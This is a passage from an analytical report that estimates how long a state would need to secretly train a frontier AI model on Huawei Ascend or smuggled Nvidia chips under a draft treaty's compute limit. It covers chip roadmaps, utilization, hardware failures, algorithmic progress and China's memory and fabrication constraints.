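A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a hundredth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. With 1,000 chips and the utilization from the first table, the smaller run would take 29 days on H100s, 37 on 950DTs, 49 on 910Cs and 96 on the fastest 910Bs. To finish in 29 days with 910Cs, the state would need about 1,700 of them.

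Neither the extra 20 days nor the extra 700 chips would be much of an obstacle. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, or about 3,200 a day, so 1,700 chips are roughly half a day's shipments. Even at 15% utilization, the lowest measured for mixture-of-experts models, the 1,000 910Cs would finish the run in 99 days.

A state could also go well past the limit with a cluster of this size. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. A cluster of 1,000 910Cs would need 247 days to complete a training run as large as gpt-oss-120B's.

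### The size of frontier runs

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is five times the compute of the run in the first table and 500 times the draft treaty's limit. The first model known to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

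Larger undisclosed runs may exist. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running in FP8 for three months at 40% utilization. The estimate reflects what Anthropic could have done with the chips it probably had, and is not evidence of the run's actual size.

In December 2026 Anthropic gave some evidence that its runs are smaller. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of the models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier. But a commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the largest models could still be above 10²⁶, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.

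The table shows how many chips a state would need to finish training runs of different sizes in 146 days, assuming 40% utilization for H100s and 30% for 910Cs. The last column compares the number of 910Cs needed with the 430,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei has enough memory to make in 2026.

| Run | Training compute | H100s | 910Cs | Share of 2026 output of 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 200 | 340 | 0.1% |
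| About the size of LongCat-2.0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,000 | 3,400 | 0.8% |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 20,000 | 34,000 | 8% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 169,000 | 39% |
| Outside estimate for Mythos | 10²⁷ FLOP | 200,000 | 338,000 | 79% |

The ratio between the two kinds of chip is the same in every row, but the number of extra chips grows with the size of the run. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the state needs 140 more chips. At the size of Grok 4, it needs 69,000 more, and the total number needed is two-fifths of a year's production of Huawei's best 16-bit chip. With a mixture-of-experts model at 17.5% utilization, that share would rise to two-thirds. The newer 950DT would help little. At 30% utilization, a run the size of Grok 4 would take 128,000 of them, or 40% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

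Training for longer doesn't solve the problem either. A run the size of Grok 4 would take 3.4 years on 20,000 910Cs, compared with two years on the same number of H100s in 16 bits and six months on the same number of B300s in FP8. At the present rate of growth, the compute used in frontier training runs would increase more than 200-fold in those 3.4 years.

China has a site that could do such a run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other evidence that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia held 910Bs and 910Cs totaling 81,000 H100e in August 2026, at a cost of $6.4 billion. At 30% utilization, the whole campus would need 48 days for 10²⁶ FLOP and about eight months for a run the size of Grok 4. To finish the larger run in 146 days, a state would have to hide a cluster 1.6 times the size of Horinger. The chips exist, but diverting that many to a secret project would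 be very hard.

Anthropic's disclosure weakens the argument that slow chips keep a covert project away from the frontier. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a leading model, the state needs 34,000 910Cs instead of 169,000. Huawei ships 34,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in about 11 days. BackslashN calls this bad news for agreements that rely on limiting compute, and another commenter expects covert projects to be easier than is assumed in one such plan. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

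However, Anthropic reached these results with methods that a covert project might not have. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A state with only enough chips for the final run would have trouble developing the methods that make a run of 10²⁶ FLOP so productive. It could copy published methods or steal others, and the estimate of 34,000 chips is most relevant to a state that can do either.

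### Which input matters most

The baseline for the next table is a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 20,000 910Cs at 30% utilization, which takes 247 days. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Days | Longest ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 to 1,235 | 500 |
| Number of chips | 50,000 to 10,000 | 99 to 494 | 5 |
| Ascend model | 950DT in FP8 to the slowest 910B | 187 to 689 | 3.7 |
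| Utilization | 50% to 15% | 148 to 494 | 3.3 |
| Error in counting training compute | 30% either way | 173 to 321 | 1.9 |
| Rated speed of the 910C | 783 to 752 TFLOPS | 246 to 257 | 1.04 |

How long a covert training run would take depends far more on its size than on anything else, so an analyst estimating the time should first ask what the state is trying to build. The number of chips matters second most, and for a hidden cluster it is the input outsiders are least likely to know.

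Once the size of the run, the number of chips and the chip model are fixed, utilization is the main uncertainty. The dispute over the 910C's rated speed matters much less, since a drop in utilization from 30% to 29% has almost as much effect as the full 4% range in rated speed.

The first two inputs cancel out in the ratio between Chinese and Nvidia chips, leaving only rated speed, number format and utilization. Across the measured ranges for both types of model, a 910C cluster could take about 1 to 3 times as long as an equal number of H100s, and would take 2.3 to 6.7 times as long as an equal number of B300s.

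### Why a state can't keep adding chips

The formula treats chips and days as interchangeable, so 40,000 chips should finish a run in half the time 20,000 would take. Developers have increased both, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. If runs stop getting longer, that growth could slow, or developers could use more chips instead. But each added chip contributes less than the one before, for three reasons.

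**Batch size.** In each training step, the cluster processes a batch of text, averages the resulting corrections and updates the model's parameters once. The steps have to run in order because each one starts from the parameters the previous one produced. More chips can therefore shorten a run only by splitting each batch into smaller shares or by processing larger batches in fewer steps.

Dividing Pangu Ultra's training batch among more chips would leave the chips idle more of the time. Each copy of the model had eight pipeline stages and processed 16 text sequences per step, which left the chips idle about 7% of the time. With twice as many chips, each copy would get eight sequences, and the chips would be idle 13% of the time. With four times as many, each copy would get four sequences, and at least half the chips would be idle because a sequence can be in only one stage at a time. Quadrupling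 the cluster would therefore make it at most 2.1 times as fast. Splitting the model differently could reduce this idle time, but the chips would then have to exchange more data.

Larger batches help until they become wasteful. The corrections from a small batch are noisy, and averaging over more text makes them more reliable, so the model needs fewer steps. Once the noise is low, still more text adds little. Researchers at OpenAI described this tradeoff in 2018 with two formulas, in which *B* is the batch size and *B\** is a critical batch size that depends on the model and rises during training:

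**steps = minimum steps × (1 + B\* ÷ B)**

**tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + B ÷ B\*)**

Suppose a developer plans a run with a batch a quarter of the critical size, then decides to use eight times as many chips to process a batch eight times as large. The number of steps falls from 5 times the minimum to 1.5 times, so the run is 3.3 times as fast. But the number of tokens rises from 1.25 times the minimum to 3 times. Training the same model therefore takes 2.4 times as much compute, all of which would count towards the limit under an agreement that restricts the number of operations.

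**Communication.** After each step, the copies of the model have to combine their corrections. The amount of data each chip sends depends mainly on the size of the model and hardly changes as the number of copies grows, but each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks if the batch stays the same size. For example, if a step takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of communication that can't overlap with it, four times as many chips would cut the arithmetic to 2.5 seconds but leave the communication at 1 second. The step would be 3.1 times as fast, taking 3.5 seconds instead of 11, and communication would take up 29% of it instead of 9%. A larger network also has more layers of switches and more places where one slow link can delay every chip. Epoch AI expects this overhead to grow as frontier training moves to tens of thousands of chips.

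A developer with slower chips reaches these limits sooner because the same work takes more chips. In the first table, 34,000 910Cs replace 5,000 B300s, so the developer has to divide each batch among almost seven times as many chips. Each 910C also consists of two dies that the software may treat as separate processors.

Since a single fault can stop a whole run, a cluster with twice as many parts stops about twice as often. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s and reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of the run, or about eight a day. Hardware faults caused most of them. That works out to one interruption for every 2,100 chip-days, or about one every six years for a single H100.

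The share of time a cluster loses is

**share lost = number of chips × minutes lost per failure ÷ (chip-days between failures × 1,440)**

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The minutes lost include the restart and the work done since the last saved copy of the model. If the cluster saves a copy every 10 minutes, it loses 5 minutes of work on average. With another 10 minutes for the restart, each failure costs 15 minutes. The table applies this to Meta's failure rate.

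| Chips | Failures per day | Time between failures | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8 | 3.1 hours | 8% |
| 20,000 | 9 | 2.5 hours | 10% |
| 34,000 | 16 | 1.5 hours | 17% |
| 169,000 | 80 | 18 minutes | 83% |

The first row fits Meta's report that it used more than 90% of the time for training. The utilization figures above describe steady operation, so they don't include time lost to failures. Failures would lengthen a run on 20,000 910Cs from 247 days to 274. To finish in 146 days despite them, the state would need about 43,000 910Cs instead of 34,000, since the added chips also fail.

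Under these assumptions, the cluster's useful output peaks at about 101,000 chips, when half its time is lost to failures. Adding more chips would slow the run down. Without faster recovery, 169,000 910Cs therefore could not complete a run the size of Grok 4 in 146 days. Cutting the time lost per failure from 15 minutes to 5 would raise the peak to about 300,000 chips. Developers reduce this loss by keeping spare machines ready, holding recent copies of the model in memory and restarting only the affected part of the cluster.

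Chinese chips may fail more often than H100s, and an earlier Meta run gives an idea of how often a less reliable cluster can stop. While training OPT-175B on 992 A100s, Meta had at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures in about two months, and it estimated more than 70 automatic ones. Together, that is about one restart per 570 chip-days, almost four times the rate in Meta's later run. At the OPT-175B rate, 34,000 chips would stop about every 24 minutes, and losing 15 minutes per stop would waste more than 60% of their time.

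The LongCat-2.0 training run suggests that Ascend clusters can do much better than this. Pre-training reportedly took about as long as it would at Meituan's steady daily pace, which leaves little time for stoppages, even with 50,000 processors. But Meituan had years of experience with the chips, so a new team could expect more interruptions at first.

### Test runs and debugging

The figures so far cover only the final training run. Before it starts, a developer has to choose the model's design, test the data, write software for the chips and find faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together. If this work took half as many chip-days as the final run, a project with 20,000 910Cs would need 371 days instead of 247, before counting failures.

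Half is only an illustration, since developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on experiments. Experiments can take enough compute to constrain even OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the smaller scale of GPT-5 partly to a lack of time and compute for the experiments a larger run would have required. Serving customers takes chips too. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst says it would have been irresponsible to tie up about half of OpenAI's chips on one training run for three months. A covert project has no customers to serve, so it could use all its chips for experiments and training.

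A covert team would also have good reason to delay the final run until its software worked well. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's tuning almost tripled the speed of a public recipe on 910Cs. If the team needed a similar improvement to reach 30% utilization, starting without it would stretch the run from 247 days to about 720, so even six months of tuning beforehand would save time overall.

A state could do some of the preparation without the hidden cluster. Under the draft treaty's limits on computing power and memory, it could keep ten 910Cs together without declaring them, enough to write and test the small programs that run on each chip. It could also copy designs that Chinese companies have published. But it couldn't test communication among 20,000 chips, or recovery from a failure every few hours, on only ten, so some of the debugging would have to happen on the full cluster.

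Developing a model can take longer than the chip-days needed to train it imply. Meituan worked with domestic chips for about three years before it released LongCat-2.0, whose pre-training took only about five weeks.

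## How fast the gap is closing

Huawei's chips will probably stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but each new generation should cut the length of a covert run by about half. The gap can persist despite this progress because Nvidia's chips are improving at a similar pace. A state that wants to match the newest American models needs the gap to narrow, but one that only wants to finish a run of a fixed size, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, just needs faster chips of its own, however fast Nvidia's become.

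### The two roadmaps

Huawei's 2025 roadmap scheduled a single Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. In September 2026 David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, split it into two chips with earlier launch dates. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) lists the 960DT, the version meant for training, for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third. Lockwood calculates in *Ascend 910* that the 960DT is three quarters ahead of the old plan and the 960PR one.

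The planned speeds of Huawei's next chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the estimates for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra come from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Planned date | FP8 (TFLOPS) | FP4 (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | Q4 2026 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
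| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 28,000 | 384 | 38.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 or 22 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 or 2028 | unclear | 35,000–70,000 | 192–1,000 | 22–41 |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Huawei's figures for whole systems support the speeds of the two 960s. Lockwood reports that a system of 4,096 chips will reach 8 million TFLOPS in FP8 and 16 million in FP4, or about 1,950 and 3,900 per chip. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives 120 million TFLOPS for a system of 15,488 chips, or 7,750 per chip, which fits only the 960PR in FP4. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*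 that the 960PR's FP4 speed is twice what Huawei had led people to expect.

From 2028, Huawei's new roadmap is slightly worse than its old one for 8-bit training. Tom's Hardware listed the earlier targets for the 970 as 4,000 TFLOPS in FP8 and 8,000 in FP4. Huawei has since cut the FP8 target by 10% and raised the FP4 target by 75%. Like Nvidia with the B300, Huawei is moving towards 4-bit arithmetic, which has so far been used mainly to run finished models.

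Nvidia's schedule is less certain after Rubin. It planned to sell Rubin Ultra in 2027 in a 144-chip rack called Kyber. *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis believes the rack has slipped by more than a year, to 2028. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, but its chief executive didn't address the reported delay, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026). Epoch AI says Nvidia may also give Rubin Ultra much less memory than the 1,000 GB it first planned, because memory is scarce for Nvidia too. Feynman should follow in 2028 with two stacked layers of arithmetic circuits.

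### The ratio between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. That is also the ratio of Rubin's 35,000 TFLOPS in FP4 to the 2,000 that Huawei promised for the 950. McGuire compared total processing performance instead and found a gap of about five times in late 2025, growing to 17 times by the second half of 2027.

Both estimates came before Huawei moved the 960DT forward. If the chip arrives on time, the ratio for most of 2027 will be half as large. The table compares each planned Huawei chip with Rubin.

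| Huawei's chip | Planned date | Rubin's lead in FP8 | Rubin's lead in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| 960DT | Q1 2027 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 980 | 2029 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

From 2028 the table makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it will be, since Nvidia will have newer chips by then. Nvidia's FP8 speed rose from 1,979 TFLOPS in the H100 of 2022 to 17,500 in Rubin, or about 1.7-fold a year. If Feynman kept to that pace, it would reach about 52,000 TFLOPS in 2028, 14 times the speed of a 970. Huawei's planned growth from the 950DT to the 980 is only slightly faster, at 1.9-fold a year. The ratio of Nvidia's speed to Huawei's will therefore jump with each new Nvidia generation and fall with each new Ascend, so the trend can't be judged well from a single year.

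The lag in years is steadier. Epoch AI expects it to stay at three to four years until at least 2030, because it thought the first Ascend to come close to the B200, which arrived in late 2024, would be the 970 in late 2028. On the new roadmap, the lag depends on the number format. In FP4, the 960PR should reach 89% of the B200's speed in the third quarter of 2027, which would cut the lag to less than three years. In FP8, the 970 will reach only 80% of the B200's speed in 2028, so the lag stays at about four years. The 960DT will match the H100 in FP8 more than four years after Nvidia began shipping the H100.

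The FP8 lag is the better guide for training because Huawei's largest gains are in FP4, and 4-bit training is less proven on its chips.

### Days needed for a fixed amount of compute

A covert run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 chips would take 187 days on 950DTs in FP8 at 30% utilization. On 960DTs it would take half as long:

**10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 86,400) = 96 days**

The next table repeats this for each planned chip. The figures for mixture-of-experts models are based on 8–17% of rated FP8 speed, the range estimated for the 950DT, on the assumption that later chips won't reach a higher percentage.

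| Chip | Days at 30% utilization | Days for a mixture-of-experts model | Chips needed to finish in 146 days at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 187 | 330–700 | 25,500 |
| 960DT | 96 | 170–360 | 13,200 |
| 970 | 54 | 95–200 | 7,300 |
| 980 | 27 | 47–100 | 3,700 |

With the 4,000 TFLOPS of the old roadmap, the 970 would have needed 48 days instead of 54.

At 35% utilization, 20,000 Rubins would finish the same run in nine days, ten times as fast as the 960DTs. The 960DTs would take a little over three months, which is still less than the 146 days that H100s would take in 16 bits. At the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 960DTs would take 19 days and 1,000 980s would take five days.

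Training in 4 bits could shorten these runs further. The 960 adds support for HiF4, Huawei's own 4-bit format. If a developer did 84% of the arithmetic in FP4 and the rest in BF16, roughly as in Nvidia's tests, and a 970 is half as fast in BF16 as in FP8, the chip would average about 6,700 TFLOPS. The run would then take 29 days instead of 54 if utilization held steady. FP4 is almost four times as fast as FP8 on this chip, but the run would be less than twice as fast because the 16% of the arithmetic done in BF16 would take up 60% of the time.

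Chip improvements alone would not let a state keep up with the largest training runs. McGuire estimates that the compute used in leading runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. With chips improving 1.9-fold a year, the state would have to more than double its number of chips each year to finish a leading run in the same time.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, such as better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is about a threefold fall each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. A 2025 estimate based on many benchmarks was somewhat higher but broadly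 consistent with this range.

The table starts from a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the end of 2026. It shows how long a state would need to train an equally capable model on 20,000 chips at 30% utilization as training methods improve.

| End of | Newest chip | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for equal ability, threefold fall a year | Range (5.3-fold to 1.8-fold) | Days for equal ability on 910Cs, threefold fall |
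|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 950DT | 187 | 187 | 187 | 247 |
| 2027 | 960 | 96 | 32 | 18–53 | 82 |
| 2028 | 970 | 54 | 6 | 2–16 | 27 |
| 2029 | 980 | 27 | 1 | 0.2–5 | 9 |

At the central estimate, algorithms improve faster than the chips do. Even a state that never replaced its 910Cs could train today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in nine days by the end of 2029, because the model would then need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a legal limit on compute stays fixed, the same progress makes a run at the limit more dangerous. In 2029, 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP now.

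The later rows are much less certain than the first two. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they do useful or dangerous work. Researchers at MIT argued in 2025 that most of the historical gain came from a few changes that help mainly at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, progress could be uneven, and smaller runs would gain less from it than larger ones.

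A covert project also has to learn the new methods before it can use them. Chinese companies have published many of theirs, but leading American developers keep much of their work secret. An agreement could also slow progress. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs.

### How well Huawei met its earlier targets

Huawei has met its recent launch dates, but many of the chips it sells are slower than the ones it announced. It launched the 950PR on 20 March 2026, within the first quarter as planned, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). The 950DT was due in the fourth quarter, but in June Huawei's cloud business was planning to offer it as early as August, according to WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026). By September Huawei described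 the Ascend 950 as in commercial use, though it may have meant only the 950PR.

Huawei had promised 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8 and 2,000 in FP4 for both versions. Lockwood's figures show what it delivered:

| Product | FP8 (TFLOPS) | Difference from promise | FP4 (TFLOPS) | Difference from promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, 36 cores | 1,034 | +3% | 2,007 | 0% |
| 950PR, 32 cores | 919 | −8% | 1,784 | −11% |
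| Atlas 350 card, 28-core 950PR | 804 | −20% | 1,561 | −22% |

The card also has 112 GB of memory instead of the full chip's 128. If the 960DT falls 8% to 20% short of its promised FP8 speed, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 105 to 120 days instead of 96.

A state may not be able to get 20,000 chips as soon as they launch. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted it can't make enough chips to meet demand, and that some of the new figures aren't yet backed by a datasheet. Huawei has also put off a full expansion abroad because it can't meet demand in China.

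### Larger packages

Huawei can't get most of its planned speed increase from better transistors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the dies for both the 950 and the 960 on its N+3 process, so the 960 will need either more silicon or a more efficient design to double the speed. The 970 will probably move to N+4, which fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Its planned FP8 speed is 3.5 times that of the 950DT, so the remaining factor of 2.9 has to come from other sources. If all of that came from added silicon, a 970 would need about 2,300 square millimeters of silicon in total, or six dies the size of the two in a 950.

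Building a chip from several small dies is cheaper than building it from fewer large ones. The 960 would need about 1,600 square millimeters of die area, so Huawei could use four 400-square-millimeter dies or two 800-square-millimeter dies. At the defect density implied by a 20% yield for the 910C's dies, 38% of the smaller dies would work but only 15% of the larger ones. Two working large dies would therefore use 2.6 times as much wafer area as four working small ones.

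Using four dies creates other problems. The dies have to exchange data quickly enough to act as one chip, and the assembler has to mount all of them and the memory without a fault. A failed package also wastes more good parts than one with fewer dies. Epoch AI thinks poor yields at the packaging companies could reduce the number of chips and raise their cost.

A 960 made this way would be twice as fast as a 950 but would use twice as many dies, so Huawei would get no more operations per second from each SMIC wafer. A covert project would still benefit, because it could run the same computation on half as many chips, with fewer machines to connect. China's supply of computing power would grow only if SMIC made more wafers or a larger share of its dies worked.

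Nvidia is also enlarging its packages. A chipmaking machine can print at most about 850 square millimeters at once. TSMC plans packages 5.5 times that size in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, including the space for memory.

### SMIC's processes and Chinese EUV machines

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, and N+4 should fit about 137 million. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. TSMC plans to bring a denser process, A16, into production by 2028 and another, A14, by 2029. Epoch AI expects SMIC to move to N+4 and then N+5 over the next five years but to stay at about half of TSMC's density.

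The limit comes from SMIC's deep-ultraviolet machines, which already need several passes to print the finest layers. More passes would raise the density but slow production and add defects.

Chinese extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines would remove that limit, because their shorter-wavelength light prints finer patterns in fewer passes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to be usable until after 2030.

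A working prototype could still be years from mass production. The Dutch company ASML, which makes all the EUV machines in commercial use, built its first prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV reached the market only in 2019. Chinese engineers know EUV works and can study ASML's methods, so they may need less time. But a first working chip in 2028 would come too late to affect the 970, and probably the 980.

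### Memory for the next chips

The 960DT's early launch date depends on memory that China could not yet make in volume in late 2026. Eight stacks of HBM3E, with 36 GB and 1.2 TB/s each, would supply the 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s that Huawei has announced. CXMT only began trial production of HBM3E in 2026, so a launch in the first quarter would need CXMT's early output, another supplier or smuggled stacks. The first 960DTs could be scarce even if Huawei launches them on time.

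The 960DT also needs three times as much memory as the 96 GB version of the 950DT. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for 240,000 of these 950DTs in 2026. The same amount of memory would supply only 80,000 960DTs. The 960DTs would have a combined FP8 speed of 160 million TFLOPS, compared with about 221 million for the 950DTs if each reaches the 919 TFLOPS that Huawei lists for the Atlas 950. Huawei could reduce this loss by selling a 960DT with less memory.

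The 970 needs even faster memory. Epoch AI infers from the chip's planned bandwidth that Huawei expects its suppliers to make memory that performs between HBM3E and the next generation, HBM4, by the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is now about two generations behind the best.

China's HBM supply should grow quickly. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of that output to fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. On these assumptions, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028.

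But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, counting only the Ascends with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI made this calculation before Huawei announced the new dates, and assumed Huawei would still be selling mainly 960s in 2028. If 970s made up much of that year's output, Huawei would get 80% more FP8 speed from each gigabyte than with 960DTs.

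### LogicFolding

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting a chip's logic circuits between two or more layers of silicon and bonding them face to face. The transistors stay the same size, but a chip with two layers can hold up to twice as many in the same footprint. Some signals also travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across the die, so the chip can run faster and use less power.

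Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first. It reports that its folded Kirin chip of 2026 has 54% more transistors per square millimeter of footprint, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. It plans to raise the Kirin line's density from 238 million transistors per square millimeter in 2026 to 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. The 2031 chip would match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process, though Epoch AI expects it to be less efficient and more expensive than a chip actually made on that process.

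The first Ascend with LogicFolding is the 990, planned for 2030. AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, about half of the two-layer stacks made from untested dies will have two good layers. With the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies work, and little more than 1% of the stacks do. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid much of this loss, but it rules out the simpler method of bonding whole wafers together. An Ascend also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

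China's packaging companies have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in a similar way. US export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools. Besi, the Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, made 45% of its sales in China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. But some of the machines that etch and fill the vertical connections are restricted, and those machines matter more as the number of layers grows.

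Huawei could also bond memory directly onto the logic. Data now enter a die through its edges. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the area available for arithmetic but only doubles the total edge length, so a larger die gets less data for each arithmetic circuit. Connections across the whole face of the die would grow in proportion to its area. Bonding memory this way could raise utilization as well as rated speed, but it is a prospect for the 2030s. Nvidia plans to sell stacked logic in Feynman two years before the first folded Ascend, and on a much denser process.

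### The case for a faster catch-up

Optimists argue that comparisons of single chips miss Huawei's strengths. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in linking them. The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that Huawei is narrowing the gap through LogicFolding, large linked systems and in-house memory. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of the linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne, and plans to connect up to a million chips in one cluster.

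Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best with large systems, but doubts that they make up for slower chips. In Nvidia's racks, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that with 8,192 chips, so it connects them in levels: 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system. Data that cross several levels share links with other traffic and may have to wait. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

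Software could improve faster than hardware. Export controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, and each developer that trains a large model on them exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks this could start a cycle in which better software attracts more developers, though it is still at an early stage. Wang counted 5,270 developers active each month on Huawei's AI chips. If their work raised utilization for mixture-of-experts models from 17% to 34%, a training run on existing chips would speed up as much as it would from replacing the 950DT with the 960DT.

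Sceptics answer that Nvidia is improving in the same ways from a stronger position. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, it would produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia, down from 5% in 2025. A hundredfold increase in its production would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

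The better evidence supports the sceptics, who doubt that Huawei will catch Nvidia this decade. But their figures compare national industries, and a covert training run would need only a tiny share of China's AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028 using Chinese HBM alone. That is roughly one million 960DTs, and a 20,000-chip cluster would use 2% of them.

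## Which chips a state could keep outside an agreement

A covert run might use smuggled Nvidia chips instead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought Nvidia chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, in violation of US export rules. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 146 days on 20,000 H100s, which is 3% of that stock, and 247 days on the same number of Ascend 910Cs.

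Some of the smuggled chips are much faster than H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the roughly 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s. In FP8, 5,000 of these could finish the run in 146 days, which would take 34,000 910Cs. That is less than 4% of the B200s and B300s smuggled that year.

The percentages understate how hard it would be to collect these chips, because many different companies already own and use them. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A state would have to take chips from several owners and would probably end up with a mix of models. It has much more direct control over Huawei's output and could order thousands of identical chips. Its choice would also depend on which kind of chip inspectors can count.

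### How Epoch AI estimates the smuggled stock

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways, first from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and then from evidence from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal.

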